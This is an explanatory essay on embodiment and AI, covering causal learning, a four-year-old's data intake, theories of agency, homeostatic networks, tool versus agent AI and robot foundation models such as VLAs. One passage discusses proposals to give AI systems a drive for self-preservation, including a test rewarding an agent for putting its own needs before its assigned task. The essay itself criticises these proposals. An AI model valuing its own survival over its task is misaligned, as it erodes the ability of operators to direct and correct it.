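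Moravec made the more modest claim that robotics would be the *fastest* route to solving the hardest problems. He forecast robots with the abilities of reptiles in the 2000s, robots that learn like small mammals in the 2010s and robots that model their surroundings like monkeys in the 2020s. Meanwhile, conventional AI would perfect reasoning separately, and the two would merge in the 2030s. One of the hard problems was common sense. A medical program of his day might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. Current chatbots avoid this mistake. They use neural networks, which Moravec listed among the fads of the 1980s, and they learned to avoid it mostly from text.

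### Kittens, barometers and causes

Another argument says that a learner can't discover what causes what just by watching. A barometer's needle drops before a storm, so an observer can use the needle to predict storms, but pushing the needle down won't make it rain. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who studies causation, writes $do(x)$ for setting $x$ by hand, which gives

$$P(\text{storm} \mid \text{needle low}) > P(\text{storm} \mid do(\text{needle low})) = P(\text{storm}).$$

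For any two variables, $P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, so without further assumptions, a table of observations fits "$x$ causes $y$" as well as "$y$ causes $x$". The two hypotheses differ in what happens to $y$ when someone sets $x$, and testing this requires an agent that can act.

The usual evidence that acting matters to a developing animal is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963, and Paolo and colleagues cite it as such. Held and Hein raised pairs of kittens in the dark and gave them light only during sessions in a striped drum. One kitten walked around the drum in a harness. Bars transmitted its movements to a small gondola carrying the other kitten, so both saw much the same thing. The walkers later put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a glass floor with a drop beneath it. The passengers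 did neither reliably at first, but did both after two days of running free in a lit room.

Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, explain what is wrong with the strong reading of this result. The carried kittens may have seen as well as the walking ones but not learned which leg movements went with which sights, and their quick recovery fits this explanation. In a later replication, some of the carried kittens could control the motion of their own cart, and others sat still in front of moving toy cars. None of them could walk during these sessions, yet their legs responded correctly at the cliff. The researchers concluded that attention to a changing scene is what matters. But these kittens could still turn their heads and eyes, so they weren't entirely passive.

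A newer version of the experiment used mice on trackballs in virtual reality. One mouse's walking changed the display for both, and the other mouse's visual cortex developed poorly. That mouse had no control over what it saw, but its view also had no regular connection to its movements, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to separate them in people. They blindfolded 35 pairs of volunteers and gave each pair two linked devices that turned distance into vibration. One partner moved the devices while the other's hand was moved passively, and both then judged which of two objects was wider. The movers had no clear advantage, although several participants reported using strategies that didn't involve feeling the space.

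In *The Contribution of Active Body Movement to Visual Development in Evolutionary Robots*, a robot's visual system and behaviour developed differently depending on whether the robot moved itself or something else moved it. Taken together, the experiments support the idea that learning to control a body takes practice with that body, but they are poor evidence that learning about causes in general requires such practice.

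The main reply to the causal argument is that text records other people's interventions as well as their observations, in sources such as lab reports, repair manuals and complaints that a recipe failed when the cook used less flour. A reader can learn from these that pushing a barometer's needle does not change the weather. Software agents also intervene directly whenever they change code and rerun the tests. Text still lacks interventions that nobody has made or written down, such as testing how a particular gripper slips on a particular wet plate.

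### Worlds made of software

If learning requires action but the action can happen in software, a virtual world might substitute for a body. *Intelligence without Robots* (Etzioni, 1993) made this case in reply to Brooks, using "softbots", programs that act inside an operating system or a database. These environments are real rather than simulated, so a file that a softbot deletes is gone. Experiments are also easier to run there, and researchers can study planning without first solving vision and balance. The softbot that Etzioni's group was developing at the University of Washington had to plan with incomplete information and revise its plans while carrying them out, as robots do. Etzioni concluded that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research.

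Many advocates of embodiment have conceded that learning by interaction need not involve a physical body. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment includes sensing and acting in a virtual environment. Paolo and colleagues expect simulators to drive progress as data sets do now. They also consider the systems that choose posts on social media closer to embodiment than language models are, because those systems learn almost entirely from how users respond. Like their router example, this supports learning by interaction, but not robots in particular.

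Tan and Jaiswal still want the final test to take place in the physical world, which is messier than any simulation and never repeats itself. One of their examples is planning a route, which depends on the headroom and on how much weight the floor will bear. A model can learn from text that it should check the floor. In a simulation it can practise on floors that give way, but only where a programmer has made them do so. Virtual worlds are therefore a reasonable substitute for a body for learning to plan, test and recover, but a worse one when the lesson depends on physical details that nobody thought to include.

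### How much a four-year-old sees

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, argues from quantity, saying that text contains too little data to teach a machine how the world works. In the version that Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, sets out, a four-year-old has seen 50 times more data than the biggest language models. The comparison is a ratio,

$$R = \frac{T \times r}{N \times k},$$

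where $T$ is the child's waking time, $r$ the rate at which the eyes send data to the brain, $N$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, and $k$ the number of bytes per token.

LeCun takes 16,000 waking hours, so $T$ is $5.76 \times 10^7$ seconds. Each eye has a million optic nerve fibres, and each fibre carries 10 bytes a second, so $r$ is 20 million bytes a second and the child's total is about $1.15 \times 10^{15}$ bytes. The text is $10^{13}$ tokens at 2 bytes each, or $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes. That gives a ratio of 58, which rounds down to the published 50. (The published line also multiplies by 0.75 words per token. That factor doesn't belong there, and including it would push the ratio up to 77.)

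The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* gives a different version, in which all the text on the internet and the data the child has taken in each come to about $10^{14}$ bytes. With the same waking hours, that implies the eyes send only about 1.7 million bytes a second, less than a tenth of the earlier figure. Other estimates of what the optic nerves carry are lower still, at roughly 1 to 10 megabits a second.

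| Rate from the eyes | Child's total (bytes) | Text (bytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million bytes/s | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | 58 |
| 10 megabits/s | 7.2 × 10¹³ | 2 × 10¹³ | 3.6 |
| 1.7 million bytes/s | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 1 |
| 1 megabit/s | 7.2 × 10¹² | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.36 |
| 1 megabit/s | 7.2 × 10¹² | 10¹⁴ | 0.07 |

Estimates of the ratio between a four-year-old's input and a language model's training data differ by a factor of 800. If only words are counted, the model receives far more than the child. Frank (2023) puts a child's language input at no more than about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. GPT-3 trained on 500 billion tokens, more than 8,000 times as many.

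LeCun's defence is that video is also very redundant, so raw bytes are only part of his argument. Redundancy helps a system that learns by predicting one part of its data from the rest. That may be right. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the more serious objection that the comparison should include blind and deafblind people, as well as the images that current models train on. A child blind from birth gets nothing useful through the optic nerve and still becomes generally intelligent. Turing similarly guessed that the brain uses most of its storage to keep visual impressions, and that a billion bits would be enough to play the imitation game, at least against a blind man. Helen Keller, whom he cited, is a less clear example than he suggested, because she could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

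Even if the numbers held up, they would support learning from video, which a fixed camera can collect without acting in the world. LeCun himself proposes a system that predicts what happens next in a scene in abstract terms, without predicting every pixel. Tan and Jaiswal observe that his work on such models hardly mentions embodiment.

### Learning from consequences

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, argue that an agent must learn by acting but doesn't need a body to do so. They say that imitation of human data is reaching its limit, because the good data is running out and can't contain discoveries that no human has made. An agent trained only to imitate people of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by appealing to spirits, an idea people got past by testing it against the world.

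Silver and Sutton want agents that learn over months or years from a continuous stream of their own experience. They think the reward should come from an action's results, whereas today it often comes from a person who rates the action before it is carried out. One of their examples is a health agent that follows a user's sleep and exercise through wearable devices. Their best evidence is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs by humans, then generated 100 million more by trial and error, with feedback from proof-checking software rather than the physical world.

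The difficulty for this view is explaining how a system acquires a broad range of abilities. AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi entirely by playing against itself and surpassed every human, but each trained copy could play only one of the games. The systems that can discuss law, cookery and bicycles got that range from human writing. Experience may do more to improve a system at one task than to widen the range of tasks it can do. Systems also learn best from experience when feedback is quick and clear, as it is from a proof checker, whereas it might take ten years to find out whether a health plan worked.

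### The record of models without bodies

By December 2026, AI models without bodies had solved major open problems in mathematics, and they often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They had learned mainly from text, images and code, and also through a good deal of trial and error in software.

This refutes the general form of Brooks's claim, that advanced reasoning must grow out of a machine's own perception and movement. Christopher Kanan, a computer scientist who contributed a statement to *NeuroAI and Beyond*, wrote that language models and the tools around them can only mix old ideas in new ways. That looks wrong too, or else empty, because most human mathematicians would be proud of a proof that combined known ideas in a way nobody had managed before. The same evidence counts against the view that text is too thin to support serious reasoning.

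The causal argument holds up better, because these models didn't learn only by reading. They also learned from whether their code passed its tests and whether a proof checker accepted their proofs. Their record therefore supports Silver and Sutton's view about as strongly as it counts against Brooks's, though it doesn't show how much of the models' success came from experience and how much from the human text they learned from first.

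Moravec's paradox has, if anything, become starker. Machines now prove theorems that defeated generations of mathematicians, but clearing an unfamiliar kitchen table is still a research problem. Tan and Jaiswal never accepted exam results or expert knowledge as proof of general intelligence, and their test required a wide range of everyday physical tasks. The mathematical results therefore don't refute their position, but this is partly because of how they define general intelligence. If it includes handling plates, a machine needs something to handle them with, but that doesn't tell us whether the learning has to happen through a body.

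Kanan would split the term AGI in two. He thinks a machine that can answer anything and work through software is already arriving. The second kind is a humanlike mind that keeps learning throughout its life, pursues its own goals and needs some form of embodiment for grounding. He expects the first such mind by the mid-2030s and doesn't think it will be a language model. Mathematical results can't settle that prediction. Continual learning is also a separate requirement from having a body, because a robot whose model is frozen after training can't keep learning, which is the fault Paolo and colleagues find in chatbots.

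The most plausible version of the thesis is that acting in the world lets a learner get by with less data. A five-year-old has heard at most about 60 million words and can already talk, plan and explain. No language model like GPT-3 got that far on so little text. The difference could come from what the child does with her hands, what she sees, the people who answer her, or brain structure she inherited through evolution. Evidence from people born blind and children who have hardly ever walked suggests that neither sight nor moving around accounts for most of the difference.

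## Whether a body makes a system an agent

Even if a machine can learn without a body, it may need one to have goals of its own. Nothing happens to a chatbot that gives a bad answer, while an animal that makes bad decisions goes hungry. Some philosophers and neuroscientists conclude that only something like an animal is really an agent. Whether they are right depends partly on how demanding an account of agency one accepts.

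### A thin account and a thick one

The working definition of an agent, as something that pursues a goal by choosing and correcting its actions, is minimal. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) collects several definitions of roughly this kind. The loosest, from Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, covers anything that one can view as sensing its environment and acting on it. Barandiaran and colleagues object that such definitions use words like "goal" and "action" without explaining them, and propose a fuller account with three conditions.

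*Individuality* means that a system marks itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by constantly rebuilding its own membrane. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it useful to group them. On this view, a robot usually counts as one thing much as the workplace does, because its parts are bolted together and its designer treats them as a unit. But then we have to explain what makes the designer one thing, and appealing to another observer starts a regress.

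*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is an active source of what passes between it and the world. Spending energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird spends very little and is still doing something. They write the condition as

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q,$$

where $S$ is the state of the system, $E$ the state of its environment, and $Q$ the conditions under which the two affect each other. The first two equations are symmetrical. The third says that for some period $T$ the system changes a few of those conditions, $p$. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who slips off it fall in the same way, but the diver's own muscles brought the fall about.

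*Normativity* means that the system acts by norms it generates itself. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremors, but the tremors aren't actions, because they aren't directed at any goal of that person's. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions. Its actions keep it alive, and it dies if it does the wrong thing.

On this account, being alive is enough for agency but isn't required. Barandiaran and colleagues allow that other self-sustaining things, such as habits or patterns of brain activity, could be agents. Tomczyk notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the three conditions don't mention life.

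### Five machines

Barandiaran and colleagues tried their conditions on gases, cells and kittens. Applied to machines, the two accounts come apart quickly.

| System | Selects and corrects actions | Individual in its own right | Active source of the interaction | Norms of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Barely | No | Barely | No |
| Robot vacuum | Yes, for one job | No | Yes | No |
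| Robotaxi | Yes, for one job | No | Yes | No |
| Software agent | Yes, for many jobs | Probably not | Yes, once started | Probably not |
| Language model driving a borrowed robot | Yes, with uneven success | No | Partly | No |

A thermostat counts as an agent on the thin account, even though it has only one measurement, one target and one switch. Anyone who wants to exclude it has to add a requirement about how many options an agent weighs.

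The vacuum is a better test of the thick account, because its trip back to the dock looks like self-maintenance. But unlike a cell, whose processes run down for good if it stops, a vacuum can sit in a cupboard with a flat battery for months and work again once someone charges it. An engineer also chose the battery level at which the vacuum returns to the dock.

A robotaxi picks its own lane but not its destination, and the company bears the consequences if it drives badly. Tomczyk argues that the thick account, unlike accounts based on intention, can cover systems that include people. If so, the whole company, with its cars, mechanics and engineers, may be a better candidate for agency than the robotaxi. The company earns money and repairs itself, and it would disappear if it stopped doing so.

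Software can also come closer to the thick account than a vacuum does. Ma and Narayanan imagined an agent that has to earn money by a deadline. If its earnings also had to pay for its server, failing to earn enough would shut it down. A vacuum risks less when it misses a patch of carpet. But someone would still have set the agent's target and could restart it from a copy.

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) finds that language models fail on individuality, because a model isn't the product of its own activity and isn't even directly affected by it. They also fail on normativity, because they don't generate their own goals, and partly on asymmetry, because they don't start and sustain their own interactions. The paper considers it too early to judge robots that run on such models. A robot body does seem to help with asymmetry, since its cameras keep feeding the model new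 situations to respond to. But a body does nothing for the other two conditions. If the owner takes the robot back, the model is no worse off and can control a different one.

So agency doesn't require a body on the thin account, and a body isn't enough for it on the thick account. Miller (2025) takes a position in between in *An Eye for an ’I’*, arguing that an agent must be able to sense and change the world it inhabits, which some current AI models do in a small way, and that a high level of agency requires physical sensors and limbs. In one of Miller's examples, a program that had learned the video game Breakout struggled when someone moved the paddle up the screen, while people adapted almost at once. Miller suggests that people had an advantage because they were still using the same hands and eyes, whereas for the program it was as if its hand had moved a metre away. That may be part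 of the explanation, but people also have years of other experience, so the example can't show how much the body contributed.

The thick account has a problem with norms. Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, finds a troubling ambiguity in how enactivists define value. A hunger striker illustrates the difficulty, since they are plainly an agent but act against the needs of their own body. Barandiaran and colleagues can answer that a person also maintains habits and a social identity, and that norms may come from those. But the more kinds of self-maintenance they allow, the harder it is to explain why a machine would need a body to have any of them.

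It is also unclear what a machine loses by failing the thick test. A robot that could clear any table in any kitchen would be useful regardless of whose norms it followed, and in practice a general-purpose agent needs to meet only the thin account. The thick account would matter in practice if having something at stake made a system more capable.

### Goals from a body that can fail

The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think a body would make a system an agent. Researchers often treat intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which, Man and Damasio (2019) write in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, leaves open the question "whose goals?" They answer that an agent in an unpredictable world should have self-preservation as its overarching goal. Living things preserve themselves through homeostasis, which keeps the body's internal state within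 the range that supports life. Man and Damasio propose building robots that can sense danger to their own existence, as Science News explains in *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*. Such robots would then have to develop something like feelings to guide them. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not report an experiment.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, ran an experiment in software, without a robot. A small neural network learned to read handwritten digits. Its learning rate, which sets how much each example changes the network, depended on which digits it chose to "ingest". Digits from 5 to 9 raised the rate and digits from 0 to 4 lowered it. At intervals of, for example, 100 images, the network guessed the current digit. It then trained two simulated copies of itself on recent images, one at its current rate and one at the rate the guessed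 digit would produce. If the second copy was more accurate, the network ingested the digit. Misreading a digit could therefore damage its ability to learn.

The researchers then made the world unstable by repeatedly swapping the labels of two digits, so that images of 0 might count as "nine". With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did best. The homeostatic network was only slightly worse at up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or one every 100 images, the ordinary network fell almost to chance while the homeostatic one kept improving.

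This is a real advantage, but it's doubtful that vulnerability explains it. Man and colleagues compared the network only with ones whose rate was fixed or varied randomly. A network that adjusted its rate according to recent accuracy, without any digits to ingest, might have done just as well, and they acknowledge that they didn't test standard methods for adjusting the rate. The programmers also wrote in the rule that higher accuracy was better. The network therefore had no norm of its own by the standard of Barandiaran and colleagues, who exclude systems that only optimize a function fixed from outside.

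Damasio is also a co-author of Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025), *Embodiment in multimodal large language models*, which *Neuron* published in April 2026. The paper distinguishes external embodiment, the interaction with the world that roboticists already work on, from internal embodiment, a lasting model of one's own internal state, which language models lack. Kadambi and colleagues propose giving models variables for energy, heat stress and arousal that change over time and alter the model's rewards. They also propose new tests, including one in which an agent would have to keep its internal state stable by "resting" or looking for "food", even when that conflicted with its assigned task. Another would measure whether agents help each other when one agent's state affects the other's.

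Kadambi and colleagues' main example of what current models lack is the point-light display, about a dozen dots that mark the joints of a human body. People immediately recognize the dots as a person, but Google's Gemini 2.0 labeled them a constellation. Later versions recognized the figure, but all three models shown in the paper failed when the picture was turned by 20 degrees. This is weak evidence for internal embodiment, because the models had improved without acquiring any hunger or fatigue, and the researchers expect more training to fix such failures. They also cite simulated agents that learned to help each other only when their internal states were linked. That evidence is more relevant, though those agents weren't language models. The paper reports no system built to its design.

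### Needs without bodies, and bodies without much control

The *Neuron* paper more or less concedes that needs can be simulated. According to McNulty (2026), in the University of Southern California article *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world*, the researchers don't think AI has to copy human neurobiology, and a better simulation of what internal states do would be enough. But a program on a server can have a simulated energy level too. Someone might object that a number labelled "energy" isn't a real need, and Man and colleagues make much the same complaint about earlier homeostatic robots. Their remedy, which also required no body, was to let the network's choices affect its own ability to learn. The argument therefore supports giving machines something to lose, but not necessarily a body.

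People with very little control over their bodies are a problem mainly for views like Miller's, which tie a high level of agency to sensing and manipulating things. Someone with locked-in syndrome may be able to move only their eyes, but can still make plans, refuse treatment and run a household through other people. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for this, since in extreme cases they require only that a system can halt an interaction. The case doesn't refute Damasio either, because a paralysed person still has a living body that can fail. It does show that an agent's capacity to decide is separate from its capacity to act physically.

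The most practical objection is that giving machines a drive for self-preservation may be unwise. Man and colleagues raise it themselves, asking of robots optimized for self-preservation, "what could possibly go wrong?" They mention giving machines more feelings as a solution, so that they can understand the self-interest of others and have empathy. Kadambi told McNulty that today's AI has "no built-in costs or disincentives", and that the need to survive restrains living things. But that need also makes them fight, hide and steal food, and people who are capable of empathy still harm each other. A household robot does need to avoid falling downstairs, but it can do so because a broken robot can't finish the laundry, without valuing survival for its own sake. The proposed test that rewards an agent for putting its own needs before its task seems to train the more dangerous kind of agent,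 which does value survival for its own sake.

### Paying for finished work

The commercial argument for agents does not depend on a theory of bodies, since a customer who wants the washing-up done has no reason to care about one. The argument starts from a distinction between tools and agents drawn by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Both calculate which action $A$ would maximize some quantity $P$, given data $D$. A tool then displays the result to the user, while an agent carries out $A$. Google Maps, for example, is a tool because it suggests a route but does not drive the car.

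Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that this arrangement won't last. People don't want good directions, they want to be at their destination without having driven there. Keeping a person involved also limits speed. If a machine does a fraction $f$ of a job and becomes $k$ times faster, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/k}.$$

When a person's checks take up half the time, $f$ is 0.5, and even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the overall speed. The checks may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By around 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that laboratories make AI agentic because users want it.

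Branwen adds that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose what to learn from. In the essay's example of a robot arm, a system that only studied a data set of random arm movements would find almost no successful grips to copy. A system that tried its best guess, saw the result and tried again could gradually learn to grip. This is right about random movements, but robot companies record people steering the arms, and those recordings are full of successful grips. The example shows that someone has to act to produce good data, but it doesn't show that the finished product has to do so.

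Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, makes the main case on the other side. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that nobody needs one agent that can do everything, though he doesn't deny that agents are useful. People value AI for particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no single service requires every ability. Meeting a general demand for new services does require a general ability to develop them, but that can itself be a service. Together, these services could be as capable as any general agent while each had a limited task. Training on open-ended, humanlike tasks is compatible with this view, because the resulting skills can be used in products with narrow goals.

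Drexler also expected developers to cut costs by removing abilities that a part didn't need, which would keep the parts narrow. An efficient translation program, for example, would never plan a vehicle's path. That prediction has held up poorly, since general-purpose language models now translate, write code and move simulated robot arms. The rest of the model has held up better, because people still mostly use these systems for limited tasks that begin with a request and end with a result. Drexler admits that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and that interacting services could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

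### A home robot that gains one skill at a time

Suppose a company sells a robot that folds laundry, and every month or so the company adds another skill, such as loading the dishwasher, wiping tables or putting away toys. At first the robot asks its owner to approve each step. If Branwen is right, the approvals go first, because the owner soon tires of them. Next, the owner stops wanting to choose between skills and just asks for a tidy flat by six o'clock. The company therefore adds a program that picks the skills, orders them and retries any that fail. The robot was arguably already an agent in the thin sense when it folded laundry unsupervised, but now it acts as an agent in tidying the whole flat.

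Drexler could accept nearly all of this and describe the coordinating program as one more service. The difference would show when the robot came across a bread machine it couldn't operate. In his version, it would report the failure rather than experiment until it had taught itself, and the company's development system would train a new skill, test it and send it to every robot. Drexler points out that $N$ machines gather a given amount of experience in about $1/N$ of the time one machine would take, and that each can then download the skill. Over the years the company could offer almost any chore without any robot having worked one out for itself.

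This would work better for bread machines than for emergencies, because a robot can't wait for an update while a jug is tipping over. The skills also have to work in sequence, since each one starts from whatever state the last one left the room in. Twelve skills make 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, and 30 skills make 870. The robot is a bundle of narrow products unless its coordinator can handle goals and combinations of skills that engineers didn't prepare for, in unfamiliar homes. If it can, the robot has general-purpose agency, even if it consists of separate services inside.

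Branwen's commercial argument explains why the robot would come to work unsupervised better than it explains why it would become more general. Customers who pay for folded laundry reward a robot that folds without help, which makes it more autonomous on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales but no more general. The need for generality is partly explained by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom the essay quotes. He holds that the economy contains too many kinds of task, which change too often, for anyone to write special software for each. That is a reason to want either a general coordinator or Drexler's automated development system, but a company could buy either one without having learned anything from folding laundry.

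## How one model comes to run many robots and tasks

The leading robot-learning companies now train one large model, called a robot foundation model, on many tasks, often with data from many robots, and then adapt it to each job. This replaces training a separate policy from scratch for each skill, using only demonstrations of that skill. The companies hope that jobs overlap enough that a model that has learned to close a gripper on a mug won't have to learn it again for a jug, and that one that has learned from the web what a dishwasher looks like won't need robot data to recognize it.

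### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

The most common kind of robot foundation model is the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. An encoder cuts each image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The words of the instruction are also turned into lists of numbers, and most designs do the same with the current angles of the robot's joints. All of these go into a vision-language model already trained on web images and text to caption pictures and answer questions about them. If the instruction is "put the mug next to the plate", the model relates the patches that show the mug to the word "mug". A final stage turns the model's resulting internal state into an action.

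The model learns mostly by imitation. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,l,a)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o, l)\big],$$

where $D$ is a set of demonstrations, $o$ the images at some moment, $l$ the instruction and $a$ the action that the person steering the robot took. If the model gave that action a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 0.11, and if it gave it 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. Nothing in the formula refers to whether the mug ended up next to the plate, so the model learns a demonstrator's hesitations along with the skill.

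### One movement, encoded two ways

VLAs differ most in how they represent the action $a$. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023), which introduced the term VLA, output movements as text. It divided the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and used each bin's number as a word. The vision-language model therefore needed no new parts and could train on questions from the web and robot demonstrations together.

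As an illustration, suppose that a gripper should move 2 cm forward and 1 cm down and then close, and that it can move up to 5 cm either way in one step. The bin for a movement $x$ is

$$b = \left\lfloor 256 \times \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}} \right\rfloor,$$

so 2 cm forward gives 256 × 7/10 = 179.2, which rounds down to bin 179.

| Quantity | Demonstrated | Bin | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
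| Forward | +2.00 cm | 179 | +2.01 cm |
| Sideways | 0 cm | 128 | +0.02 cm |
| Up | −1.00 cm | 102 | −1.00 cm |
| Three rotations | 0 | 128, 128, 128 | nearly 0 |
| Gripper | closed | 255 | closed |

The model outputs "179 128 102 128 128 128 255", one number after another. Rounding introduces an error of at most a fifth of a millimetre, which hardly matters. A bigger problem is that the loss treats the numbers as unrelated words, so a model that confidently chooses 178 instead of 179 gets the same penalty as one that confidently chooses 3. The model also generates the numbers slowly. An arm that receives new targets 50 times a second needs 350 numbers for one second of movement, and the largest version of RT-2 produced only one to three actions a second. Physical Intelligence later developed FAST, a way to compress the numbers that made training about five times faster.

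Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) produces a whole sequence of movements at once, as continuous numbers, by a method called flow matching. It starts from random noise and pushes the noise step by step towards a plausible movement. Let $A$ be the demonstrated sequence, about 50 steps long, and $\varepsilon$ random noise of the same shape. For a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, training mixes the two and asks the network $v_\theta$ for the direction from noise to movement:

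$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon, \qquad \mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| v_\theta(A^{\tau}, \tau, o, l) - (A - \varepsilon) \big\|^2 .$$

In the forward part of the same movement, $A$ is 2 cm. If the noise is −1 cm, the mixture at $\tau = 0.4$ is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0.2 cm. The network receives 0.2, the value of $\tau$, the images and the instruction, and should predict 2 − (−1) = 3. When the robot is working, it has no demonstration to copy, so the network starts from fresh noise, say −1 again, and takes ten steps, each a tenth of the direction it predicts. If it predicts 3 every time, each step adds 0.3 and the result is 2 cm. The real model does this for every number in the sequence at the same time.

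Starting from noise is useful because people do the same job in different ways. If half the demonstrators pass a vase 3 cm to the left and half pass it 3 cm to the right, a network trained to minimize squared error would learn the average and hit the vase. With flow matching, some starting noise leads to the left route and some to the right. Dividing actions into bins also avoids the collision, because the model can put half its probability on each side.

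Physical Intelligence now combines the two methods. In its paper on "knowledge insulation", the company found that training a vision-language model together with an untrained action network damages what the model learned from the web. To prevent this, it trains the vision-language model to predict compressed action tokens, and lets the flow-matching network use that model's internal state without altering it during training.

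### Dividing the work by speed

A vision-language model with billions of weights is slow, but a humanoid that starts to tip has to correct itself very quickly, and even a fixed arm has to keep moving while new images arrive and objects slip. *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial on Physical Intelligence's models, treats this conflict between slow models and real-time control as the central difficulty of the approach. A common solution is to use several networks that run at different speeds.

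Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid controlled by three systems. If someone tells the robot to carry the bowls to the counter, System 2 interprets the sentence and the scene and produces a latent, a list of numbers that encodes the goal. System 1 combines this latent with images from cameras in the head and palms, readings from touch sensors in the fingertips, and joint positions. It outputs a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0 turns those targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced, for instance when the weight of the bowls pulls it forward.

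System 0 has only 10 million weights. Figure trained it entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once, to reproduce over 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. It replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. It also has an advantage over older designs, which used separate controllers for walking and handling. Lifting something changes a robot's balance and stepping forward changes its reach, so older robots tended to walk, stop, steady themselves, reach and then walk again. In Figure's main demonstration, a robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, performing 61 actions in the right order, and closed a drawer with its hip because its hands were full. The demonstration shows a successful run, and Figure gives no success rate.

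Google DeepMind connects its levels more loosely. Its planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can call a VLA as a tool (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The planner splits a job into steps, requests one, watches the video, and decides whether to go on or try again. Because it sends commands and doesn't have to share internal states with the level below, it can also direct Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot Spot through its existing software. Hansen and Xu tested the planner with a real VLA, a simulated one, and a person steering the robot remotely. The human operator is a useful control because a failure under a skilled operator is more likely to be the planner's fault.

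The planner still struggles to judge how far a job has progressed. It was right 57.4% of the time when sorting video frames into five levels of progress. It was better at finding the moment when something happened, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. That is good enough for tidying a room, but one example given is deciding when to stop pouring coffee, where stopping a second late could overfill the cup.

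### Predicting the video first

A vision-language model learns largely from pictures and captions, so it may be able to name a jug without having learned much about how water behaves when the jug tips. Some researchers therefore start from a video generator. Given the current image and an instruction, it predicts the next few seconds of a video in which the job gets done, and another component works out the movements that would turn each frame into the next. If $o'$ stands for the future images, and the instruction adds nothing once those images are fixed, the probability splits into two factors:

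$$p(o', a \mid o, l) = p(o' \mid o, l)\; p(a \mid o, o').$$

Only the second factor needs recordings of robot actions. Videos of people doing tasks, such as pouring from a jug, can help train the first. A VLA learns $p(a \mid o, l)$ directly, and learns whatever physics it needs as a by-product of copying movements.

UniPi (2023) was an early model of this kind. Generating video was too slow for a robot to respond to what happened, and a predicted video can look convincing while showing something impossible, such as fingers passing through a handle. DreamZero, the model in Nvidia's *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), partly solves the speed problem. It has 14 billion weights and predicts video and actions together, fast enough to update a real robot's movements seven times a second. In Nvidia's tests, it did more than twice as well as leading VLAs at new tasks and in new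 environments. Training it on 10 to 20 minutes of video of people or other robots, with no record of their actions, raised its success at unfamiliar tasks by over 42% in relative terms. In March 2026, Nvidia previewed GR00T N2, a robot foundation model that uses this design instead of its predecessors' VLA design.

LeCun's proposal to predict the future in abstract terms has led to a different method. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025) on over a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It is a world model, meaning that it predicts what will happen next. To choose an action, it compares the predicted results of many possible actions with a picture of the goal. It used robot arms to move objects in laboratories that had supplied no training data, but took about 16 seconds to choose each action.

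The distinction between these models and VLAs is already becoming less clear. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 is a VLA, but along with the instruction it can receive a picture, generated by a small world model, of how the scene should look after the next sub-step. That seems a sensible compromise, because a picture takes much less computation to generate than a video and still shows where the mug should go more exactly than words do.

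### Moving to another body

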